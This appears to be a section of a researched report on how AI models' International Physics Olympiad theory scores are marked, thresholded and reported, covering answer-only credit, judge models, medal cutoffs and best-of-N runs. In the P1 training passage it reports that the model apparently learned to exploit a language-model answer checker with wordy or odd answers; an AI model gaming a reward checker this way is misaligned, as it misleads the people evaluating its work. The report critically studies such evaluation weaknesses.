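Yu and colleagues' comparison on IPhO 2024 makes it possible to estimate how much working contributes to a real score. The previous section gave the step-level scores. These are the answer-level scores for the same two solutions, next to the human expert's marks:

| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert | Answers, Flash judge | Answers, GPT-4o judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: expert | Answers, Flash judge | Answers, GPT-4o judge |
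|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, A | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Problem 1, B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Problem 2, A | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Problem 2, B | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Problem 3, A | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Problem 3, B | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Total | 24.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 12.3 | 11.1 |

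With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro has accepted answers to questions worth 18.8 marks in total. The expert gave it 24.8 marks, so at least 6.0 of them, or 24%, must be for work that did not end in an accepted answer. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the minimum is 6.4 of 18.7 marks, or 34%. The actual amounts are higher by any marks the expert deducted on questions with accepted answers.

The share is larger for the weaker solution because a solver who gets most results right has few questions left on which partial credit can matter. The answer-only scores separate the two models by about as much as the expert's marks do (6.5 marks against 6.1), so they would be enough to rank these two. They are much less suitable for comparing the models with students. Yu and colleagues put the gold threshold for that exam at 20.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passes it on the expert's marks but misses it on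 its answers alone.

Checkers sometimes reject correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics tests that score final answers. On four of them, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In PHYBench, which includes olympiad-level problems, 40 of the 56 apparent failures were correct answers that the grading program had rejected, 13 came from faulty questions or faulty official answers, and 3 were the model's own mistakes. In one of the 40, the program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6P/18.

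PHYBench uses a rule-based program. Where a language model helped with the checking, as in the undergraduate test UGPhysics, Ansari and colleagues found only 3 wrongly rejected answers among 22 apparent failures. Yu and colleagues' procedure also backs up its program with a model, so it should wrongly reject relatively few equivalent formulas. It could still misjudge estimates, because the checking prompt doesn't mention the ranges that IPhO schemes accept for many numerical answers. If the checker wrongly rejected some answers in the IPhO 2024 solutions, some of the 6.0 and 6.4 marks are for correct results. The audit could not detect wrong answers that a checker accepted, because the physicists on those four tests saw only questions that the model had apparently failed.

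Much of a score under Yu and colleagues' rule can come from final answers alone. For each part, the combined score must be at least as high as both the answer score and the step score, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's total with the Flash judge is at least 25.1. Accepted answers earn 18.8 of those marks regardless of the working, which is up to three quarters of the total. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share is up to two thirds. The share grows as models improve, and a model that gets every final answer right receives full marks even if no human or machine has checked its steps.

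### Inflation or repair

Huang objects that the rule inflates scores if models reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning. He notes that this happens often in mathematics and says that it could also happen in physics. The clock example above shows that it can. It is harder to establish whether this has raised any published IPhO score by much.

The Flash judge's marks for answers clearly exceed its marks for steps only in part A of Problem 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5.2 marks for its answers there and 4.7 for its steps, so the rule adds at least 0.5. The human expert also gave this part 5.2, so the judge may have missed some valid steps, perhaps because the solution skipped a line or used a different method, and the answer check restored the marks. On Huang's reading, the extra half mark would instead reward answers that the working doesn't support. The GPT-4o judge also seems to have missed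 valid steps. It gave only 3.4 for the steps in this part, 1.8 below the expert's mark, and using the answer score instead would have put the mark 0.4 above the expert's.

That overshoot is the only case among the table's 24 part scores where the answer mark is higher than the expert's. GPT-4o accepted answers worth 5.6 marks, and the expert gave 5.2 for the whole part. Either the expert found fault with the working behind a correct answer, which is Huang's case, or GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer. The Flash judge's lower figure of 5.2 makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

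Totals for whole parts can't settle the matter. A part might have two sub-questions worth 1 mark each. On one, the model gets the right answer but shows only half a mark's worth of valid working. On the other, it gets the wrong answer with the same amount of valid working. The answer score and the expert's total are both 1.0, so they appear to agree perfectly, although they differ by half a mark on each sub-question. Yu and colleagues' rule would give 1.5, even with a judge that marks every step correctly.

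To decide between the two readings, one would need the answer mark, the step mark and an expert's mark for each sub-question separately. Where the answer mark aᵢ is higher than the step mark sᵢ, the expert's mark hᵢ divides the excess:

aᵢ − sᵢ = (hᵢ − sᵢ) + (aᵢ − hᵢ)

If hᵢ lies between the other two marks, the first bracket is credit that the judge wrongly withheld, and the second is inflation. Yu and colleagues store the judge's mark for every scoring point, so mainly the expert's marks are missing. The expert would only have to read the sub-questions where the two automatic marks differ in this direction, ideally without seeing either mark. It would also help to record whether the solution skipped each unmet scoring point, replaced it with another valid method or got it wrong. Huang gives full marks in the first two cases if an expert can verify the argument, so his objection to the rule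 is about the third.

Such a test would measure only the inflation that the rule adds. A judge can also be too generous with the steps, as the Flash judge probably was in part B of Problem 1. The answer score there happened to match the expert's mark, but the rule kept the higher step score. Taking the larger score can correct a judge that is too strict, but not one that is too generous.

### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

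Huang's evidence from mathematics is Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. They collected solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families and had experts with doctoral-level training find the first wrong step in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained an error rose steeply with difficulty:

| Source of the problems | Correct-answer solutions | With a faulty step |
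|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

If olympiad physics were like the last two rows, an answer check would give full marks to a lot of faulty work. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, as well as false statements. An IPhO scheme would often give full marks to a solution with missing conditions or justifications, because most lines give marks for a particular equation. The team also discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because the experts couldn't agree on them, so the percentages describe the clearer cases.

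*Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) reports figures for physics that look even worse. It tested very small models on secondary-school problems. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B each chose the correct answer more than 40% of the time, but their reasoning was fully correct only about 10% of the time. If both percentages refer to the same questions, at least three in four of their correct answers came with flawed reasoning. However, the questions were multiple choice, so a solver who can't derive anything will still pick the right option fairly often. IPhO contestants have to produce a formula or a number, and the models with gold-level scores are far larger. These results show that the problem exists in physics, but they are a poor guide to how large it is in those models.

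*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for models much closer to current systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. All the questions needed several steps of reasoning, and none was multiple choice. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained at least one false step.

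Most of these errors did not affect the argument for the answer. Eight were either corrected later in the solution or part of a line of reasoning that the model abandoned. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the requested result. The argument for the answer failed in only 2 of the 154 solutions (1.3%).

Both failures involved answers that are easy to get right by luck. One question asked, in part, whether a property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that it goes down because the amplitude of a vibration decreases. The property was a frequency, which also goes down, but for a different reason. The other question asked how many energy-like values in a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of them were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are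 below 14, so the count was still right.

In IPhO problems, a model is much more likely to reach the correct answer by accident when it is a small whole number, such as the threshold of 2 in the clock problem, or a choice between two options, such as the two models of bubble growth in the champagne problem, than when it is a formula with four or five symbols. Teams could reduce this risk with little extra work by requiring step marks for sub-questions like these, even if they accept final answers without working elsewhere.

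The count of 24 is uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models, and the two sources agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases. The lead author settled the disagreements and set the final label for 16 of the 24. Everyone who helped set the labels could see the correct answer, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook. There were only 2 failed arguments in 154 solutions, so the true rate of failed arguments could plausibly be anywhere up to about 5%.

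A rough calculation still indicates the possible effect on a score. Suppose a current frontier model gets all 40 sub-questions of IPhO 2025 right and makes hidden errors at these rates. About half a sub-question would then rest on a failed argument. At 0.75 marks per sub-question, a strict marker who gave nothing for it would deduct only 0.4 marks. About six more sub-questions would contain a lesser error. If each lost one average scoring point of 0.15, the loss would be 0.9 marks, though many of these errors would lose nothing under a scheme that only adds marks for correct work. On these assumptions, answer-based credit would inflate the score by at most about one mark out of 30.

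The models in Yu and colleagues' 2025 paper were weaker and probably made hidden errors more often, but no one has measured how often they used invalid reasoning to reach correct answers to olympiad physics problems.

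## Turning a theory score into a medal

Because IPhO medals also depend on the experimental exam, each research team has to choose its own gold threshold for theory. For IPhO 2025, the published thresholds range from 19.4 to 23.4 out of 30, and many models score in between.

### Four thresholds for one exam

Yu and colleagues set the gold threshold at the lowest theory score of any student who won gold, which they give as 19.7. Qiu and colleagues report the same statistic as 19.4. They also rank the contestants by theory score alone. There were 37 gold medals, and the 37th contestant in that ranking has 20.8. Zhao and colleagues use 23.4 for gold and describe their thresholds only as "theory-score aggregates from the official rankings".

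The last two columns of the table apply each threshold to the IPhO 2025 scores of the 30 models in Yu and colleagues' study and the 14 in Zhao and colleagues' main evaluation.

| Threshold | Source | Meaning | Golds among 30 models | Golds among 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4 | Qiu and colleagues | Lowest gold medallist | 3 | 12 |
| 19.7 | Yu and colleagues | Lowest gold medallist | 3 | 11 |
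| 20.8 | Qiu and colleagues | 37th-best theory score | 2 | 10 |
| 23.4 | Zhao and colleagues | Not explained | 0 | 6 |

The official results explain why the 37th-best theory score is higher than the lowest gold medallist's. According to Chandler, the student with the best theory score came second overall, and the student with the best experimental score came eighth. The best theory score was 29.2 and the overall winner had 43.2 out of 50, so the theory winner can have had at most 14 of the 20 experimental marks. At least one student outside the top 37 on theory won gold because of their experimental score, and at least one student in the top 37 missed gold.

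The difference between 19.4 and 19.7 is unexplained. Both teams describe the same quantity, so one may have made a mistake, or they may have used different versions of the results. The drawing tasks that Yu and colleagues left out don't explain the difference, since scaling 19.7 down to their maximum of 29.4 gives 19.3. The difference decides the medal for one model in the table, MiniMax M2.7, which scored 19.64.

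The 23.4 threshold is harder to explain. The median theory score of the real gold medallists was 22.8, so at least 19 of the 37 would miss gold by this standard. Qiu and colleagues' rankings imply that only 13 to 18 of the 406 contestants reached it. Zhao and colleagues may have averaged the gold medallists' theory scores, which could well give a figure slightly above the median.

Their chemistry threshold doesn't fit that guess. They set gold at 36.6 out of 60 for the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. The official results from IChO (2025) list every student's theory score. The 40 gold medallists averaged 47.4, with a low of 39.35, and the 40th-best theory score overall was 42.96. All three figures are above the threshold. It does match the silver medallists' average of 36.62, but that may be a coincidence, and the same rule could hardly produce 23.4 in physics.

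Zhao and colleagues' threshold is therefore stricter than the usual rules for physics and more lenient than those for chemistry. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly reached gold in both subjects, scoring 36.71 in chemistry. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, that score would earn silver.

None of these thresholds is official. Yu and colleagues worked out these theory-only cutoffs from the medallists' scores, as they explain in an appendix to the original paper. However, PhyArena, the public leaderboard for their tests, advertises "official medal cutoffs", and the team used similar wording when they presented the work in 2026.

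### GPT-5 with and without gold

GPT-5 gets gold in one of these studies but not in another. Yu and colleagues report an average of 22.3 marks over eight runs, scored by a judge model, against a gold threshold of 19.7. Zhao and colleagues had two medallists mark it, and they gave it 21.8 against a threshold of 23.4.

GPT-5 missed gold because of the threshold, not because the medallists marked more strictly. The two studies' scores, 21.8 and 22.3, differ by only half a mark, while their thresholds, 23.4 and 19.7, differ by 3.7 marks. If the thresholds were swapped, 21.8 would earn gold and 22.3 would not. With a threshold of 20.8, both scores would earn gold.

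The lower medals have the same problem. Yu and colleagues set the silver cutoff at 12.1 marks and Zhao and colleagues set it at 17.0, so the 15.2 marks that the medallists gave Qwen3 235B would earn silver under the first cutoff but bronze under the second.

The marking can also affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's medal. The model scored 21.4, 22.7 and 24.1 in the three studies. All three scores earn gold at any threshold up to 20.8, but only 24.1 does at a threshold of 23.4. Differences in preparation, marking and luck change the medal only when the threshold falls between the lowest and highest scores.

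Yu and colleagues also compare model scores out of 29.4 with student scores out of 30, which puts the models at a disadvantage of at most 0.6 marks. This changes no gold medal for 2025 under the team's own threshold of 19.7. The closest model below it, the reasoning version of Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 19.0 and would reach only 19.6 with all the missing marks. That would be enough for gold under Qiu and colleagues' threshold of 19.4. Multiplying every model score by 30/29.4 would be a simple correction, but it assumes that the model draws as well as it calculates. Leaving the same tasks out of the students' scores would be better, but this requires their marks for individual sub-questions.

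### What the missing experiment changes

Choosing the lowest gold medallist amounts to a generous assumption about the experiment. Let G be the official minimum for gold out of 50. A student with theory score T and experimental score E wins gold if

T + E ≥ G

The gold medallist who scored 19.7 in theory must therefore have scored at least G − 19.7 in the experiment. A model with 19.7 in theory would need the same experimental score to match that student's total. The student's experimental score was probably unusually high, because their theory score was the lowest of all the gold medallists.

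The chemistry results show how much difference this can make. That olympiad gives 60 marks for theory and 40 for practical work, the same proportions as the IPhO. The lowest theory score among the gold medallists was 39.35, and 20 silver medallists scored higher. A theory threshold of 39.35 would give gold to 60 students instead of 40. One silver medallist scored 46.83 in theory, outscoring 21 of the gold medallists.

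Using the 37th-best theory score as the gold cutoff avoids this, because it gives gold to the same number of students as the real competition (apart from ties) and uses only the exam that the model took. It seems the fairest of the four for a theory-only comparison. Reaching this cutoff still doesn't mean the model would win gold at a real IPhO, since nobody knows how it would do in the laboratory. A model that scored nothing there would have at most 30 marks out of 50.

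The lowest medallist's score also depends on a single student and can be strange. For IPhO 2024, Yu and colleagues' thresholds are 20.8 for gold, 11.1 for silver and 3.6 for bronze. Someone evidently won bronze with 3.6 marks out of 30 in theory and a much better experimental score. Under these thresholds, InternVL3-9B, a small open model, would get bronze for its 3.7 on that exam but no medal for its 4.7 on the 2025 exam, where bronze required 7.2.

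The score needed for gold also changes from year to year. GPT-5's 20.2 on the 2024 exam is silver, while the same score from the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 2025 exam is gold. Differences in exam difficulty justify some of this change, but the 2024 thresholds also reflect events unrelated to the theory exam. Physics Today's *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* reports that flawed experimental kits prevented some students from finishing, and that the IPhO board revised the scoring to accommodate them. This could have changed who won medals, and therefore the lowest theory score among the medalists. The US team, which won five golds in 2025, also stayed away in 2024 because of a travel advisory for Iran, the host country. Since the IPhO gives gold to a fixed share of contestants, the absence of a strong team makes gold slightly easier for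 the others to win.

A medal threshold from one year shouldn't decide medals in another. Zhao and colleagues apply the 2025 chemistry thresholds to the 2026 exam, but they award no medals for IPhO 2026.

### Averages and best runs

A student takes the exam once, but a team can run a model many times. If the team reported only the best run, the score would rise with the number of attempts, even with the same model. For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight about 1.4. In Qiu and colleagues' test, reporting the best of five would typically raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 21.4 to about 22.7, nearly the median for human gold medallists.

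An average is less misleading, but it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. Suppose one model always scores 21, and another scores 19 half the time and 23 the other half. Both average 21 and pass a threshold of 20.8, but the second would miss gold in half its attempts. The share of runs that reach the threshold is closer to what a medal means for a student, who takes the exam once.

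That share can be well below 100% even when the average passes. If Physics Supernova's scores are roughly normal around its average of 23.5, the agent would reach 20.8 in almost every run, but Zhao and colleagues' 23.4 in only a little more than half. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would reach 20.8 in about 70% of runs. These percentages are rough because five runs give a crude estimate of the spread.

The spread varies between models. Zhao and colleagues had three models solve IPhO 2026 three times each, and the same judge model marked every run. GPT-5.5 got 29.75 every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash varied by 2 marks and Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.5. For a model as variable as Claude Opus 4.7, a single run is weak evidence of whether it merits gold if its usual score is within a mark or two of the threshold. GPT-5.5's scores can vary too, as its two interleaved scores on IPhO 2025, given earlier, are on opposite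 sides of 23.4.

### What 14th of 406 means

Qiu and colleagues report that Physics Supernova ranks 14th among the 406 contestants and that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranks 30th. Physics Supernova did not compete, so the team compared the agent's average of 23.5 with the students' theory scores and found that 13 students had scored higher. The rank does not show where the agent would place in the overall standings, in which the student with the best theory score came second.

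Students' scores are close together in this part of the list. The 19th-best theory score was 23.0, half a mark below the agent's average. Half a mark is about three average scoring points, so a slightly stricter marker could have moved the agent down five places. Variation between the agent's runs matters even more. A run one standard deviation below the average would score 22.7, and Yu and colleagues count 21 gold medallists above that score, so the agent would rank 22nd at best. A rank range based on the individual runs would have been more informative than a single rank.

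Averaging could also understate the agent's rank, because it removes most of the luck from the agent's score but not from the students'. Some of the 13 students above it probably scored better than they usually would. If every student could average five attempts, their scores would be closer together, and an average of 23.5 might rank higher than 14th. Nobody can measure this, because each student takes the exam only once.

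The students' marks, unlike the agent's, had also been moderated, so an exact rank overstates the precision of the comparison. A claim such as "around the level of the top 20 or 30 students on theory" would be easier to defend.

### What a medal claim should state

A careful team first reports the score, the maximum, the number of runs, the spread and who did the marking. It then gives the gold threshold and explains how it derived it, preferably with the share of runs that reached it. The team should also state that the model took only the theory exam, and whether they left out any tasks that counted for the students. If the score is close to the threshold, it helps to show whether another common threshold would change the medal.

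Physics Supernova could report most of this in a few sentences: "The agent averaged 23.5 out of 30 on the IPhO 2025 theory exam over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Our own experts marked the solutions. The 37th-best student scored 20.8 on the same exam, and 37 students won gold on theory and experiment combined. The agent did not take the experimental exam."

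## Reported IPhO scores and who marked them

Few published scores come with all of those details, and it is often unclear who did the marking. Judge models produced most of the scores on IPhO 2025, many of them at Shanghai AI Laboratory. After Yu and colleagues released *HIPHO*, overlapping teams there used its marking method on their own systems. Yu, Yao and colleagues built an agent (*PhysicsMinions*, 2025). Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained an open model that reads only text (*P1*, 2025), and Luo, Wang and colleagues trained one that also reads images (*P1-VL*, 2026). Google also used a judge model, according to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

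In the table, "HIPHO" means that each question's score is the larger of its answer mark and its step marks. "Scheme" means marking against the official scoring points. For agents, the last column refers to the underlying model.

| Exam | Published | System | Score | Marker | Rule | Model out before the exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sept 2025, Yu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
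| 2024 | Feb 2026, Luo and colleagues | P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | 25.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
| 2025 | Sept 2025, Qiu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | Team's experts | Scheme | Yes |
| 2025 | Sept 2025, Qiu and colleagues | Physics Supernova | 23.5 | Team's experts | Scheme | Yes |
| 2025 | Sept 2025, Yu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | Yes |
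| 2025 | Sept 2025, Yu, Yao and colleagues | PhysicsMinions with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5 | Judge model | HIPHO | Yes |
| 2025 | Nov 2025, Chen and colleagues | P1 | 21.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
| 2025 | Nov 2025, Chen and colleagues | P1 with PhysicsMinions | 23.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
| 2025 | Feb 2026, Luo and colleagues | P1-VL | 21.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
| 2025 | Feb 2026, Luo and colleagues | P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | 22.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
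| 2025 | Feb 2026, Luo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 25.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | HIPHO | No |
| 2025 | Feb 2026, Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | Gemini | Reference solutions | No |
| 2025 | March 2026, Huang | Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | Huang | Scheme, with lenient rules | No |
| 2025 | Aug 2026, Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | Two medallists | Scheme | Yes |
| 2025 | Aug 2026, Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | Judge model | Scheme | No |
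| 2026 | Aug 2026, Zhao and colleagues | Six models | 29.75 each | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Scheme | Yes, by announced dates |

Scores under the HIPHO rule are out of 29.4 for 2025 and 29.3 for 2024. All other scores are out of 30. The table leaves out several results, discussed below, for which it is not clear who marked the solutions.

*SciAgent* (2025) reports that its agent scored 25.0 on IPhO 2025 and 27.6 on IPhO 2024. It also gives the average theory score of the 2025 gold medallists as 23.4. Zhao and colleagues used the same number as their gold threshold without explaining it, so they probably took the average. The 2024 gold medallists averaged 25.3, well above the lowest gold medallist's 20.8.

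### PhysicsMinions and the best of 32 attempts

PhysicsMinions runs one model in several roles. The first group of roles turns each figure into a structured description, with axis labels, tick values and peaks, and checks it. The second group writes a solution and improves it. The third reviews the solution in two stages, first checking units, constants and whether each formula suits the quantity, then checking the logic, algebra and arithmetic. If the solution fails a review, the third group returns it to the second with a list of errors. PhysicsMinions accepts a solution that passes two reviews in a row and starts again after two failures in a row.

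Yu, Yao and colleagues tested the agent with four models on IPhO 2025 and averaged three runs.

| Model | Alone | With PhysicsMinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| Intern-S1 | 15.9 | 20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9.9 | 12.4 |

Three of the models end up within a mark of each other, although they started more than eight marks apart. Perhaps the agent recovers marks lost through carelessness or a misread figure, leaving only the physics that all three get wrong. A reviewer with the same misconception as the solver won't catch the error. The weakest model gains little, probably because it can't recognise its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 1.3 marks could be partly luck, given how much scores vary between runs.

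The paper's abstract gives a much higher score, 26.8, which would place the agent fourth among the 406 contestants. This is a Pass@32 score with Intern-S1, so it counts the best of 32 attempts. The same agent and model average 20.8, so taking the best attempt adds six marks.

A six-mark gap above the average is large even for the best of 32. If total scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Qiu and colleagues' test, the best of 32 would typically be about 2.3 marks above the average. Either this agent varies far more, or the team took the best attempt at each question separately, which can produce a total higher than that of any individual run. For example, a model that solves only the first of two one-mark questions in one run, and only the second in the next, scores 1 each time, but its best-attempt score is 2. Picking the best attempts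 also requires knowing their marks. The agent's score is useful for estimating what it might achieve if it could choose perfectly among its own solutions, but it is not comparable with a student's single attempt or with the average of 22.7 that the abstract gives alongside it.

A worked example in the paper shows that HIPHO's answer checker receives the accepted range for at least one question. For the mass of the bulge in sub-question B.2 of the galaxy problem, the stored answer is 675 to 1,125 million solar masses, which is the official 900 million with its 25% tolerance. The agent's answer of 821 million falls inside that range.

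### How P1 was trained

Chen and colleagues trained P1 from an open model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, rewarding only correct final answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Of the 5,065 training problems, 4,126 came from olympiads up to 2023 and 939 from competition textbooks. The team removed problems that required a drawing, a proof or an explanation, because a program can't check those answers.

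For a problem with N required answers, the reward is

R = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if answer i matches the official one and 0 if it doesn't. The model puts its answers in boxes, and a program compares them with the official answers by the rules of algebra. Two correct answers out of three earn a reward of 2/3, whatever the working looks like.

The training method then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. In a group of G attempts, attempt i gets the advantage

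Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ

P1's groups had 16 attempts at first and 32 later. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts at a one-answer problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the whole text of a correct attempt more likely, including any false steps. A derivation that fails only in its last line gets the same −0.25 as complete nonsense, so training makes it less likely too. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, the team tested the problems on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training and dropped those it never solved. They also dropped those it solved more than 70% of the time.

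Rewarding answers can still teach valid reasoning, because sound physics is by far the most reliable way to reach a formula with five symbols. But the reward doesn't train the model to fix an invalid step that leaves the result unchanged, or to write down steps that a marker would look for. HIPHO's rule also gives full marks for an accepted answer, so P1's training and its exam marking both miss these faults. P1's score of 21.2 is therefore weaker evidence of sound working than a 21.2 from human markers who read the steps.

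The team also tried adding a language model to the answer checking during training. P1's responses became much longer and its scores on test exams fell, so the team went back to the rule-based program. Chen and colleagues suggest that P1 learned to exploit the checker, for instance with wordy or odd answers, and that rewarding wrong answers does more damage than missing some right ones. More generally, a judge model that works well on ordinary solutions may fail on those of a model trained to score well with it. P1 was not trained against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this concern doesn't apply directly to its IPhO score.

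The team tracked the IPhO 2025 scores of successive versions of P1 during training. P1 did not learn from the exam's answers this way, but the team could see which versions did well on the exam. If those scores influenced when the team changed the settings or stopped training, the final score is somewhat too high. A team can avoid this by tracking progress on one exam and reporting the score on another.

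Training still improves scores substantially. On IPhO 2025, P1 scored 21.2, while a closely related Qwen3 model scored 17.1. Using P1 in every role of PhysicsMinions, with the figure-reading group switched off, raised the score to 23.2. On IPhO 2024, the Qwen3 model scored 23.0, P1 scored 24.7, and P1 with PhysicsMinions scored 25.2.

### P1-VL and SU-01

Luo and colleagues trained P1-VL with the same reward, again using only the rule-based program. They expanded the training set to 8,033 problems, most of them with images, but froze the part of the model that encodes images. Training could therefore improve how P1-VL reasons about images, but not how it encodes them.

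On IPhO 2025, P1-VL's starting model scored 19.8, just above *HIPHO*'s gold threshold of 19.7. Training raised this to 21.0, and adding PhysicsMinions raised it to 22.1. The text-only P1 scored 0.2 marks higher than P1-VL without an agent framework and 1.1 higher with one, which is surprising for an exam with so many figures. Huang suspects that the figures are too difficult for P1-VL and that misreading them does harm, whereas P1 has to guess or give up when it needs a figure. But P1 may have had image captions, which Luo and colleagues mention when they compare P1-VL with the earlier P1 agent, and a good caption can be easier to use than the figure itself. The 0.2-mark gap is too small to mean anything, and even the 1.1-mark gap could be mostly chance.

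SU-01 is a newer model with similar scores. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Physics Olympiad Reasoning on IPhO 2025* (2026) listed two entries for it, at 21.7 and 20.3, and Wizwand's *Physics Olympiad Reasoning on IPhO 2024* (2026) listed two at 25.3 and 23.5. The higher entry on each leaderboard may include extra work at inference time, as with P1 and PhysicsMinions. The leaderboards group SU-01 with models of about 30 billion parameters, so it appears to match the much larger P1.

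These scores may not be directly comparable with *HIPHO*'s. For the small version of P1, Wizwand gives 17.7 on IPhO 2025, while Chen and colleagues reported 18.5. On IPhO 2024, Wizwand's score is higher, at 23.1 against 22.3. Someone evidently ran or marked the model again. It is not established who marked SU-01.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that uses more computation on each problem. Google's announcement of the February 2026 version, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, claims gold-level results on the written section of IPhO 2025. Huang gives the score as 87.7% (26.3 out of 30).

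Google DeepMind ran the three theory problems eight times and averaged the results. Gemini judged "answer correctness" against reference solutions. The document doesn't mention the official marking scheme, partial credit or errors carried forward, so the reported 87.7% may be closer to a score for correct answers than to an exam mark.

The document also says that independent experts validated the gold-level performance, which could mean that they marked all eight runs or that they read one and agreed it was good enough for gold. The score was 26.3, so a marker could disagree with the judge model by several marks and still award gold. The experts' verdict is therefore stronger evidence for the medal than for the exact percentage. According to the same document, independent experts evaluated the mathematics olympiad answers against reference solutions, with no judge model.

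Huang argues that Deep Think probably runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google describes that model as the "core intelligence" behind it. If so, the published scores for this model on the same exam vary widely. Zhao and colleagues report 24.19, 27.30 and 29.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the run and how they presented the questions. Wizwand lists 25.1, and Huang's agent scored 30. Deep Think should be at least as strong as the plain model, yet its 26.3 is below two of the plain model's scores. The most likely explanation is that differences in how the questions were prepared and the answers marked affected the scores more than differences between the systems did.

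Huang could not repeat the test, because the Gemini app didn't appear to let users turn off web search and the Deep Think API was not generally available.

### Meta's blinded marking

Meta reported in 2026 that human markers gave its model Muse Spark 82.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 93.5%, without knowing which system had written which solution. On a 30-mark exam, these percentages correspond to 24.8 and 28.1 marks. None of the research papers above reports such blinding, though markers may still recognise a system by its writing style. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking, since the competitor's model beat Meta's own by more than three marks.

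Blinded markers can still be lenient, and every system benefits if they accept skipped steps or described drawings. Blinding also doesn't make the percentages comparable with Deep Think's 87.7%, which came from a judge model. The plain GPT-5.4 scored 20.94 in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, about seven marks below Meta's score for the Pro version. The Pro version is stronger, but Zhao and colleagues also replaced images with text descriptions and used a different marker, and nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

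### IPhO 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models on the IPhO 2026 theory exam, which students sat on 8 July. Six models tied for the top score of 29.75, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also marked the solutions.

All fourteen models scored higher on this exam than on IPhO 2025, and their average rose from 23.2 to 27.1.

| Model | IPhO 2025 | IPhO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 |
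| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.52 | 29.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.41 | 29.75 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.11 | 29.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.10 | 29.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 29.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.20 | 28.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.53 | 27.75 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 22.87 | 27.25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 19.64 | 27.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 18.97 | 22.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.94 | 21.95 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 18.92 | 20.75 |

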